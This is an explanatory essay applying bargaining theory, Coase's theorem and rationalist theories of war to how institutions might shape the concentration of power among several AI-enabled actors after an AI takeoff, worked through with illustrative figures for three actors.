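# Bargaining, Voting and Trade After AI Takeoff: Do Institutions Change How Power Concentrates?

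## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A multipolar transition is a shift to very capable artificial intelligence after which several actors, not one, hold decisive capabilities. The actors could be states, companies, groups or even individuals. Each is an AI-enabled actor, meaning that its capacity to act comes largely from AI systems it controls. Since none of them can simply command the others, they have to bargain over resources, trade, and decide some matters jointly. An institution is a set of rules for doing this, with some means of upholding them. Examples include a treaty with inspectors, a market backed by courts, and a council with a voting procedure.

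Whether such institutions matter is a causal question. If the same actors began with the same resources but under different rules, such as voting by population rather than by wealth, would power end up in different hands? If so, designing the rules is a way to shape the outcome; if not, the rules mostly record an outcome that other factors determine.

The words "the same resources" matter because actors of similar strength tend to write rules that treat them as equals. Someone comparing equal and unequal treaties would therefore probably find that equal rules occur alongside equal power, even if the rules had no effect.

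In a simple example, three actors, A, B and C, start with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's productive capacity, meaning its factories, energy, data centres and AI labour. All figures for A, B and C are illustrative, and the actors do not represent real states or companies.

### Multipolar scenarios and singletons

Chapter 11 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace's guide for an online reading group on the book, defines one as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world". In her summary, forecasting such a world requires knowing how the agents interact, in addition to the kinds of information needed to forecast a world with one ruler. Institutions are part of how the agents interact.

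In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already named the alternative a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, or (at the far edge of the definition) a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another.

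Power concentration is the share of control over resources and decisions that the few largest actors hold, and how hard it is to reverse. It is therefore distinct from whether there is a singleton. A world republic would be a singleton, yet ordinary voters might have more say in it than they have now. If three dictators split the planet between them, the world would be multipolar but power would be extremely concentrated.

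A world that starts out multipolar may not stay that way. According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways rival powers could still become a singleton. After the technological leap that produced the rival systems, a second leap could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Or the parties could unite by treaty, if they found a way to enforce it.

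Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. As historical evidence, he cites the progression from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is weak evidence about the last step, to a singleton, because earlier mergers left rivals outside, and fear of rivals was often a reason to merge. He expects better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, but wider use of cryptography to make some kinds of singleton harder to build.

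"Eventually" could also mean a long time from now. Even if Bostrom is right, the rules that A, B and C live under until then could affect which kind of singleton they get. He says that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one that results from one party's technological victory.

### Control over resources and control over people

A has half of the world's productive capacity, but that does not necessarily mean A can tell B and C what to do. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes economic power from political power. An actor with a huge AI workforce has great power to earn money and get things done, but existing laws and institutions might stop it from gaining political power over other people. The profile describes three ways an actor could get around them: using AI to seize an institution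 outright, growing so rich that institutions become easy to influence or bypass, and interfering with other people's ability to understand events and organise against it. AI may make political power easier to gain by weakening the leverage that workers and soldiers have over whoever employs them.

Formal rules can be a poor guide to who has political power. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, an AI company called Apex holds three of the nine seats on a government council, so a count of seats would give it one third of the power. But Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, and within a few years AI systems from Apex and one other firm draft most of the proposals.

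Control over resources is easier to put a number on. Economists who study markets use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a concentration index that adds up the squares of the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one actor's share of the total. For A, B and C the sum is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With three actors, the lowest value is 0.33, when each holds a third, and the highest is 1, when one holds everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives a rough "effective number" of equal-sized actors, here about 2.6. Because the shares are squared, a gain by the largest actor raises the index more than the same gain by a smaller one.

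| Illustrative case | Shares (per cent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.33 |
| Starting point | 50, 30, 20 | 0.38 |
| C loses 10 points to B | 50, 40, 10 | 0.42 |
| C loses 10 points to A | 60, 30, 10 | 0.46 |
| B and C merge | 50, 50 | 0.50 |
| A outgrows the others | 99, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 |

The index shouldn't be read too literally. When B and C merge, it rises from 0.38 to 0.50, even though A now faces an equal and is surely worse off.

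The index does not measure control over decisions. Suppose the three actors vote by share of capacity and a motion needs more than half. With 50 per cent, A needs an ally to pass a motion. If A takes one percentage point from B, it can pass any motion alone and B and C lose all their say, yet the index still rounds to 0.38. The index also does not measure reversibility, so a distribution that next year's trade could undo gets the same value as one that lasts for centuries. And it treats A as a single unit, whether A is a democracy of 300 million people or a firm whose staff are nearly all AI systems.

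### Why there may be several leaders, and what could end that

In late 2026, companies in the United States and China are competing to develop advanced AI. Some publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run the model. No single country or company dominates the wider economy either. According to 80,000 Hours, the largest national economy earns about a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. If AI scaled up the present order, the result would be roughly a world with several AI powers.

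80,000 Hours also gives reasons why capability might stay spread out. Developers may rely less on expensive initial training and more on giving a model longer to compute each answer, which could let more firms compete at the top. Competition for customers could keep putting strong models into many hands. But the products on sale don't fully show how capability is spread, because companies already use some models they have not released, and a published model is of little use for very large projects without the chips and electricity to run it.

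A runaway lead in automated AI research would end this situation most abruptly. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which then do the research even better. The first developer to automate its research in this way pulls ahead. Its rivals may do the same some months later, so whether the lead lasts depends on how far behind they were and how large the first boost is.

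*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that in early 2025 the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow about 25-fold a year once those systems matched human researchers. Total human research effort, by comparison, grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

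Small delays would matter a great deal at such a pace. If A and B both grow 25-fold a year and B is six months behind, B always has one fifth of A's research effort, because each grows fivefold in six months. At 5 per cent growth a year, the same delay would leave B only 2 or 3 per cent short. This calculation assumes that the delay stays constant. In a true runaway, A's extra effort would also lengthen the delay. Whether a runaway happens depends on whether AI researchers multiply faster than new ideas get harder to find. 80,000 Hours allows that the feedback might be weak, or might end quickly and let those behind catch up.

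A research lead could in turn become a lead in everything. An actor that kept its monopoly on the best AI and grew faster than everyone else for long enough would end up with more than 99 per cent of resources. 80,000 Hours calls this "outgrowing the world". The time it takes depends on the difference in growth rates. If A's capacity grows by 30 per cent a year while B's and C's grow by 20, A needs about 57 years to go from 50 to 99 per cent of their combined capacity. If A's capacity doubles every year and the others' still grow by 20 per cent, A needs nine years. A trade rule or treaty would therefore have decades to work in the slower case.

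The expectation of a runaway lead can cause harm before anyone has one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay on futures with one dominant AI and futures with many, describes a race in which the first to finish gains control of everything and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) takes extra effort. Each competitor's best strategy is to give up as much safety as winning requires. That amount is hard to judge because competitors can't see clearly how close the others are. Competitors who expect one winner to control everything have little reason to invest in rules for a shared world.

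### The Coase theorem

Suppose that no one gains a decisive lead, and that A, B and C have to live together. The Coase theorem, a well-known result in economics, seems at first to suggest that the rules between them hardly matter. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. If rights are clear, making and enforcing a deal costs nothing, and the parties know what each has at stake, they will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, whoever held the right at the start. An outcome is efficient if no further deal could make one party better off without making another worse off. A stronger version of the theorem adds that the parties will put resources to the same use whoever holds the right. This version also requires that the right's effect on the parties' wealth doesn't change how they want to use the resources.

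Suppose A, B and C start with 50, 30 and 20 units of capacity. A wants to run a project that would increase its own capacity by 10 units and reduce C's by 6, perhaps because the project draws on a river that C's power stations need for cooling. If A has the right to go ahead, it does, because C would offer at most 6 units to stop the project and A would turn that down. If C has the right to forbid the project, A gets permission by transferring between 6 and 10 units to C. Either way the project runs and total capacity rises from 100 to 104.

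However, the final shares depend on who holds the right. If A holds it, the three finish with 60, 30 and 14 units, and the concentration index rises to 0.43. If C holds it and the price is 8, which splits the gain evenly, they finish with 52, 30 and 22 units, and the index stays at 0.38. So even in Coase's frictionless world, a rule about who needs whose permission changes how much each party ends up with, but not whether the project goes ahead.

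Powers with no court above them will seldom meet the theorem's conditions. C's right is worth 8 units only if A cannot take the water for nothing. A may promise to pay later and then not pay. C may exaggerate its losses to push up the price, and the talks may drag on until the project is no longer worthwhile. In such cases a deal that would help both sides can fail, and an institution that makes the deal possible changes what happens as well as who profits.

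### Three answers

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic and still ask why A would respect C's right. They think institutions only reflect power, because the strong write the rules, keep them while they are convenient and then drop them. 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry about the safeguards it recommends, which people in authority might remove once they became inconvenient. It also concedes that if one developer had exclusive access to vastly superior AI, that developer alone would arguably decide what happened next. If the sceptics are right, starting capacity explains how much A, B and C each end up with, and their shares would not change under any rules they would actually keep.

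Others would answer that institutions change the distribution of power, because rules change which actions benefit each actor. One example is the moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton. Suppose B and C agree to give better terms to anyone who follows a certain code, and can tell who follows it. A may then gain by joining, although neither B nor C could have forced it to, and once everyone has joined, an actor loses a lot by leaving. Part of what restrains A is the agreement, in addition to the 30 and the 20. But A can respond by offering C a private deal good enough to make it abandon B.

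Another possible answer is that institutions change who ends up with power only under certain conditions. In Bostrom's example, the code spreads only if enough actors adopt it and if monitoring and enforcement are feasible. Timing may also matter, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AI reaches human level are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion in research begins. This answer is the easiest to check case by case, because it ties each institution's effect to facts that someone could find out. In the river dispute, those facts are how much A could take without C's permission and what A would lose by trying.

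## Working out what each actor could get without a deal

Each party to a bargain has a fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no deal. For example, A can take the river water without C's permission. Economists call the parties' fallbacks the disagreement point. No party will accept less than its fallback, so the way the parties negotiate can only affect how they share whatever a deal adds. An institution that changes the fallbacks can affect the outcome more.

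### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard way to get from fallbacks to a predicted deal comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating, and asked how much each should expect to get. His answer is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ is the first party's utility from the deal and d₁ is its utility at the disagreement point. Utility is a number for how much a party wants an outcome or a gamble between outcomes. With more parties, the product has one bracket for each.

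Nash assumed that both parties are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows what the other wants. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four conditions that lead to the formula:

- No other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
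- Changing the scale of a party's utility, for example by doubling all its numbers, doesn't change the deal.
- If some deals that the parties would not have chosen become impossible, they still choose the same one.

The product rule is the only one that meets all four conditions. To prove this for two parties, we can choose the utility scales so that both fallbacks are 0 and the deal with the largest product gives each party 1. No possible deal can then have utilities that total more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a deal with the (1, 1) deal would give a product above 1. So all possible deals lie inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger set, the only deal that meets the first two conditions is (1, 1). By the fourth condition, removing the extra deals doesn't change the choice.

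If utility is linear, meaning that a party values each extra unit of capacity as much as the last, and the parties can transfer units freely, the product is largest when everyone gains the same amount, just as 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4. Each party then gets its fallback plus an equal share of the surplus, which is the total with a deal minus the sum of the fallbacks. With three parties, a party that raises its own fallback by 3 units gets 2 more units, and each of the others gets 1 fewer.

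### The three actors with and without conflict

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that A, B and C would fight if they reached no deal, and that fighting would destroy 40 of their 100 units. If each loses the same proportion, the fallbacks are 30, 18 and 12. A deal saves those 40 units, which they split equally, so each gets 13.3 more than its fallback and they end up with 43.3, 31.3 and 25.3. The concentration index falls from 0.38 to 0.35.

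If A is immune to attack, perhaps because its defences work and the others' don't, B and C suffer all the damage. The fallbacks are then 50, 6 and 4. The surplus is still 40 units, but the deal now gives the actors 63.3, 19.3 and 17.3, and the index rises to 0.47. The actors start with the same capacity and bargain in the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how much damage each would suffer if they fought.

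A started with 50 units and accepts 43.3 in the first case only because the alternative is a war that would leave it with 30. If the alternative were peace, with each actor keeping what it has, the fallbacks would be 50, 30 and 20 and there would be no surplus to share. C's gain therefore depends on whether it would really fight. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to threats, but the extension works only if the parties are bound to carry out their threats.

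The equal split also depends on the parties having equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs describes a version of the rule that weights each party by its bargaining power. If the weights are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, A, B and C get 20, 12 and 8 units of the surplus in the first case, and end up with the 50, 30 and 20 they started with. Sceptics about institutions could say this version is the realistic one.

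Assuming linear utility probably also overstates C's share. Under Nash's rule, a party gets more when its opponent is more risk-averse, and a small actor that could lose nearly everything has more reason to be risk-averse. If C valued capacity by its square root while A and B remained indifferent to risk, C would get 24.0 units instead of 25.3.

### Patience and outside offers

Nash left out the offers and counter-offers. The economist Ariel Rubinstein put them back in a 1982 model, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain. Two parties take turns to propose how to divide a surplus of 1, and each refusal costs them time. A unit next year is worth only δ units now, where δ is below 1 and is higher for a more patient party. A proposes just enough for B to prefer accepting now to refusing and making the next offer, and B would do the same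 in its turn. Solving the two conditions together, A's share when it goes first is

(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B)

If A values a unit next year at 0.95 and B values it at 0.90, and they make one offer a year, A gets 69 per cent. If they exchange offers very quickly, it no longer matters who goes first, but A still gets about 67 per cent. When the two are equally patient, quick offers lead to an even split, as in Nash's solution.

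A party's patience depends partly on what it loses during the talks. If a dispute stops the supply of chips and C runs out first, C has to settle first. A rule that trade must continue during negotiations would help C even if it did not specify how to divide anything.

An offer from another partner affects a deal differently from income received while the talks are stuck. Suppose two parties can share 100 units, and both get nothing while they disagree. Each gets 50 if they are equally patient and exchange offers quickly. If a third party offers one of them 40 units to walk away, that party still gets 50 in the model that Binmore and colleagues describe, because a threat to leave for 40 is not believable when staying brings 50. An offer of 60 would raise its share to exactly 60. If the party could instead collect 40 units for as long as the talks were stuck, 40 would be its disagreement payoff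 and it would get 70. So giving a weak actor somewhere else to go may achieve nothing unless the alternative is very good, while income during the dispute helps even when it is small.

These results are sensitive to details. Binmore and colleagues report that changing when a party is allowed to walk out can produce several possible outcomes instead of one. In a three-party example by Avner Shaked, any division can be stable if a unit received one round later is worth at least half a unit now. The shares of A, B and C above are therefore best read as a benchmark for comparing rules, not as forecasts.

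### Side deals

So far, either all three actors agree or all three fight. But B and C could make a deal of their own.

Simply negotiating as one party would hurt them. In the first case, their joint fallback is 30, the same as A's, so they would split the surplus evenly with A and get 50 units between them, compared with 56.7 if they negotiated separately. They would get less because they would have one of two equal claims on the surplus instead of two of three. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, who extended Nash's solution to coalitions, also found that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in "pure" bargaining, where no one gains unless everyone agrees, but that it can in other situations.

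Majority rule is one such situation. *The Bargaining Advantages of Combining with Others* (2009) describes three people who divide a fixed sum by simple majority. Each can expect a third in the long run, but if two of them always act together, they can take everything.

An alliance also benefits its members if it improves what they would have in a conflict. In the earlier case where A is immune, suppose that B and C could save 25 of their 50 units by defending each other, instead of 10. The fallbacks of A, B and C become 50, 15 and 10, and the deal gives them 58.3, 23.3 and 18.3. B and C do best if they would fight together but negotiate separately, which gets them 41.7 units between them. If they also negotiated as one, they would get 37.5.

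A can look for allies too. In the first case, the three-way deal leaves A and B with a combined 74.7 units, although they started with 80. If they could make peace with each other and keep those 80 units safe, both could gain by leaving C out. If any two actors could protect their starting capacity in this way, A and B would need a combined total of at least 80 units to stay in a three-way deal, A and C at least 70, and B and C at least 50. The only division of 100 units that satisfies every pair is 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C.

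So side deals can wipe out all of C's gains and restore the starting shares, as sceptics would predict. An institution meant to help C has to make A and B worse off if they exclude C, for example through a defence pact that obliges each of them to help any member under attack.

### What a rule can and cannot change

In Nash's model, as Kıbrıs points out, two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point have the same solution, so a better agenda or a neutral chair would make no difference. Real procedures can matter, but only within limits. If only A is allowed to make offers, B and C have to accept their fallbacks or fight. In the first case, A would then take the whole surplus and end up with 70 units. No procedure could give A more than that or less than 30.

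The size of the surplus therefore determines how much a better procedure is worth. If a war would destroy only 4 units, with losses in proportion, A's share has to be between 48 and 52. Weapons that let a strong actor win with small losses would leave very little to negotiate over.

Who takes part in the bargaining matters more than how they bargain. If A and B can settle everything between themselves and only have to keep C from fighting, C gets 12 units instead of 25.3. C might get even less, because A and B could agree to take what it has. Nash ruled this out by assuming that neither party could affect the other without its consent, which fairly describes a market but not three armed powers.

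Linking issues can also shift power, because a party that is weak on one issue can use its strength on another. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Neither would give up any of these for nothing, but the package leaves both better off.

Now suppose that A is immune to attack but buys parts from C that add 10 units to A's capacity. If security and trade are separate negotiations, A keeps the parts when the security talks fail. If C can link them, A's fallback drops from 50 to 40. The surplus grows to 50, and A ends up with 56.7 units instead of 63.3. (This assumes that C can afford to stop selling.)

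| Illustrative case | Without a deal (A, B, C) | With a deal (A, B, C) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in proportion | 30, 18, 12 | 43.3, 31.3, 25.3 | 0.35 |
| Same, but C has no seat | 30, 18, 12 | 50, 38, 12 | 0.41 |
| Same, but only A makes offers | 30, 18, 12 | 70, 18, 12 | 0.54 |
| A is immune | 50, 6, 4 | 63.3, 19.3, 17.3 | 0.47 |
| Same, but B and C defend each other | 50, 15, 10 | 58.3, 23.3, 18.3 | 0.43 |
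| Same, but C links trade to security | 40, 6, 4 | 56.7, 22.7, 20.7 | 0.42 |

### Workers, soldiers and officials

The people inside A also bargain with whoever runs it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as the result of such a bargain. In their account, elites extended the vote when ordinary people could otherwise have revolted and a promise of better treatment would not have calmed them.

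Suppose that A's owners and workers together produce its 50 units. Alone, the owners could produce only 10 and the workers 5. The surplus is 35 units, and splitting it equally gives the owners 27.5 units in total and the workers 22.5. Then AI systems learn most of the jobs, and the owners can produce 43 units alone. The surplus shrinks to 2, and the workers get 6. The workers can still produce 5 units alone, but they have lost their leverage because the owners no longer lose much if the workers leave. If other employers have automated too, what the workers could get without a deal probably falls as well.

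The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, applies this reasoning to whole societies. It is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be governed worse because their rulers can live off the resource and need productive citizens less. The series argues that AI could have the same effect everywhere. In a historical example it takes from work by MacInnes and colleagues, bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite of chariot warriors. Iron later armed whole armies of ordinary men, and power spread.

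Rivalry between A, B and C could make their citizens worse off. A state that spends heavily on people it doesn't need may fall behind rivals that spend less, so even a well-meaning government would be under pressure to cut back. This is one way ordinary people could fare worse in a world with several powers than one would expect from its low concentration index.

Soldiers and officials have a different kind of leverage because they can refuse orders. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a grant-maker's 2026 call for research, uses the term "coalition substitution" for the loss of this leverage. People who wanted to centralise power used to need employees, soldiers, officials and judges to go along with them. If AI systems do most of those jobs, fewer humans are in a position to object.

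An illegal order is much less likely to succeed if it needs many people to carry it out. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop the order. If it needs ten people, it goes through 90 per cent of the time. If it needs a thousand, it almost never does. The real effect is smaller, because coups can survive some refusals and people often wait to see what others do. But automation still makes illegal orders more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people needed.

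### What could replace lost leverage

In the bargaining model, AI could greatly increase total output without making workers richer, so they might still need leverage. If A's output grew tenfold to 500 units and the owners could produce 493 of them alone, workers whose fallback was still 5 would still get 6. The owners might share more out of kindness, and could do so while giving up little of their output. The Intelligence Curse grants that abundance could keep people comfortable, but warns against relying on any arrangement in which they have no power.

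A stronger reply is that people could keep their position through votes, property or law even if nobody needs their work. Suppose the workers have a legal right to 15 of A's 50 units, as a dividend or as income from shares. If the owners must pay whether or not the two sides reach a deal, the owners' fallback drops from 43 to 28 and the workers' rises from 5 to 20. The workers then get 21 units, nearly as much as before automation. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the owners would have to pay, the workers get 13.5. If the owners could stop paying, the workers get 6, the same as without the legal right.

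The test for each of these replacements is whether it still works when the people in charge want to ignore it. Votes pass if the people or machines that control the police and the army obey the winner of an election. Shares in an AI company pass if a court can make the company pay, or if the shareholders control something the company needs to run, such as part of its computing power. Shares that exist only in a registry the company controls fail.

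Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that good institutions can survive a resource that makes the state less dependent on its taxpayers. However, the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to serve as soldiers, judges and officials, so its example doesn't show that rights can last when a state doesn't need people at all.

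Law-following AI, one of Longview Philanthropy's priorities, could replace refusal by humans more directly. An AI system in the army or civil service would refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious officer would. Longview lists unsolved problems, such as whether the system should obey an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later. If the ruler can retrain or replace the system alone, the safeguard also fails the test. Longview suggests checks such as comparing the model in use with an independent record of the approved one, though it warns that governments could misuse such tools to control how companies train their models.

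These replacements look feasible, but they all need someone other than the ruler to hold real power over the machines that enforce the rules. This is surely easier to arrange while workers and officials can still refuse to cooperate.

### Compromise between rivals who want everything

A deal between rivals with different values can create a surplus even if fighting would destroy nothing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first AI system that could control the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race is worth 50 to each.

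But the ecologists care more about rare species and majestic animals than about vast numbers of insects. The welfarists could remove the 60 per cent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least. The ecologists might consider this about 60 per cent as good as total victory. Both groups then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

The terms of a deal still depend on power. In Tomasik's second version, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so their fallback is 80 and the welfarists' is 20. With his illustrative trade-off between their goals, the ecologists get about 88 under Nash's rule and the welfarists about 34. The weaker group gains more than the stronger one but stays far behind it. Tomasik openly accepts that compromise is weighted by power, whether or not people think this is fair.

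The surplus disappears in several cases. One is when each side wants only its own thing and values every unit equally. If one AI system wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, neither gains from splitting the world in proportion to its chance of winning, unless fighting uses up or destroys resources, or one side has resources that the other can use better.

A deal is even harder to reach when a party values complete control more than proportionally. Suppose A has a 50 per cent chance of beating B and C in a war that destroys 10 of the 100 units and leaves the winner the other 90. If A's utility is linear, it would settle for 45 units. If A values capacity by its square, so that twice as much is four times as good, it would rather fight than accept less than about 64. B and C want at least 45 between them, so no deal is possible. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare, but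 a ruler who cares above all about having no rivals might have them.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. If A believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the same war, and B and C believe they have 60, the two sides demand 63 and 54 units, which add up to more than the 100 available. If the war destroyed 40 units instead of 10, they would demand only 42 and 36, and a deal would be easy to find. Mistakes about who would win are therefore more likely to prevent a deal when war would destroy less.

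Some people also refuse to trade what they consider sacred. According to Tomasik, offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on something the other side holds sacred.

Finally, each side has to be able to check whether the other is keeping its word, and to respond if it isn't. Tomasik notes that peaceful societies have courts and contracts for this but a race to build AI does not, and that the problem is worst if one faction ends up in control with no opposition left.

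## Checking whether promises survive a shift in power

A deal that would benefit both A and B can still fail if A is growing faster. A may promise to share its future gains, but by the time it has them, it will be strong enough to keep everything. If B doesn't believe the promise, it may do better to fight now, while it still has a fair chance of winning.

Suppose A and B have 20 units to share now and 80 later (again, illustrative figures). Each side loses 10 units by fighting a war, and the winner takes everything not yet shared. B's chance of winning is 0.4 if it fights now but only 0.1 later, and A will be able to dictate the later terms.

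If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 units, and A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If B waits, A can offer it at most the 20 units available now. Later, a war would be worth 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2 to B, so B would accept nothing, and A would give it nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 20 units to B, so B fights now.

Both could do better than war. If B could count on getting 10 of the later 80 units, peace would bring it 30, as much as war, and A would get 70 instead of 50. A would gladly promise those 10 units, or slightly more to make B prefer peace. But once B is weak, A would gain 10 units by breaking the promise and lose nothing. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone but fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

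### Wars without mistakes

The standard account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on a peaceful division, even though war destroys things they could have shared. Part of his answer is that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength, so each side misjudges the other. But a commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong each is and will be. The declining side fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, and may do so even if it never expects its rival to attack.

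Better forecasts could therefore make some wars more likely. If B wrongly believed that its chance of winning would still be 0.4 later, it would expect at least 22 of the later units and would wait. An AI adviser that corrected this mistake would give B a reason to attack.

Fearon's historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think German leaders' fear caused the First World War by itself, only that it made them more willing to risk war.

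Promises can also fail when striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each side again loses 10 units by going to war. A would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first, and B would win 55 per cent of the time if it did. A then needs at least 60 units to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, which adds up to more than the 100 available. Repeating the game doesn't help, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

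### How far and how fast power shifts

B's decision to fight depended on A dictating the later terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a looser test, based on the most that A could credibly promise to leave B. A could always fight later and expect 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62 units, so nobody would believe a promise that left A with less. A could still credibly promise B up to 18 units. B would then get up to 38 units by waiting, and peace would be possible.

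On this test, war is certain only if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If W stands for what a side expects from war and T for the total to be shared, and both sides value later units as much as present ones, the condition is

W_A(later) − W_A(now) > T − W_A(now) − W_B(now)

In the case above, the left side is 62 − 50 = 12 and the right side is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, so A and B can avoid war. If B's present chance of winning were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the left side would rise to 22 and the right side would stay at 20. B would then expect 40 units from fighting and at most 38 from waiting.

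Between these extremes, the bargaining procedure determines whether there is a war. If A and B split the later gains equally, as in Nash's solution, B gets 8 of the later units, for a total of 28, and still fights. A rule that gave B at least 10 of the later units would prevent the war, provided the rule was still in force when A no longer needed it.

Powell's result depends on how fast power shifts as well as how much. For patient states that share the same amount every year, a single jump in one side's chance of winning leads to war if it exceeds d / (1 − d), where d is the fraction of everything that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A rise of the same size spread over many years need not lead to war.

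*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts of this kind as exceedingly rare, so there is little direct historical evidence about them. Advanced AI could make them more common. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

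The risk depends on how quickly a lead turns into military power. If A's capacity doubles every year while B's and C's grow by 20 per cent, A's share goes from 50 to 62.5 per cent in the first year. If its chance of winning rose by the same 12.5 points, Powell's formula would predict war only if fighting destroyed less than about 11 per cent of everything. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes the total isn't growing, but it suggests peace is less secure when AI makes war less destructive, or when a breakthrough produces several years of growth at once.

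### Why rulers cannot sell their power

Commitment problems also arise inside A. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) argues that Coase's reasoning often fails in politics. If it held, rulers and everyone else would bargain their way to efficient policies, whoever held power at the start. Courts can enforce a contract between two companies because the state enforces the courts' rulings. But no higher authority can enforce a contract with whoever controls the state, so those who hold power cannot bind themselves not to use it.

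Suppose A's ruler takes 30 of its 50 units of yearly output and the workers get 20. A reform would raise output to 70 units but also transfer power to the workers. They could pay the ruler 40 units a year in return and still have 30 for themselves. But the ruler could not make them pay after the reform, so he blocks it. If he keeps his power, he also can't persuade the workers to invest by promising them a larger share, because they know he could take it back.

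Such conflicts within a state can lead to wars between states. In a model of Powell's, a faction may start a war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose states A and B are dividing 100 units of resources, and the faction that rules A gets 80 per cent of A's share while in power and 20 per cent if it loses power. A peaceful division would give A 60 units but leave the faction with only a 50 per cent chance of staying in power, so the faction would expect 30 units. War would destroy 10 units and give A a 60 per cent chance of winning the other 90, and a victorious faction would have a 95 per cent chance of staying in power. A would expect only 54 units from war, but the faction would expect about 42. B would have to offer A more than 80 units to persuade the faction not to fight, and B would rather go to war than offer that much.

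*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested in a laboratory how the ability to commit affects the efficiency of bargaining. Large improvements in the players' ability to commit raised their joint gains significantly, but small ones did not. The case of A and B has a similar threshold, since B still fights when the guarantee is worth 9 units but not when it is worth 10. The players also cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak and less when it was strong. Laboratory subjects are a poor substitute for states that fear for their survival, but the result is a reason to doubt that slightly better treaties would achieve much.

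### Guarantees that need no enforcer

A could make its promise believable by giving up some of its future strength. If A gave B enough chips to raise B's chance of winning a later war from 0.1 to 0.25, that war would be worth 0.25 × 80 − 10 = 10 units to B, and A would have to leave B that much. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain from such transfers because they may save it from attack. European powers once had a similar practice, called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

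The transfer has to stay useful, though, and chips soon become obsolete. It can also give the recipient enough power to pose a new threat. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded that Finland hand over some small islands that Stalin considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

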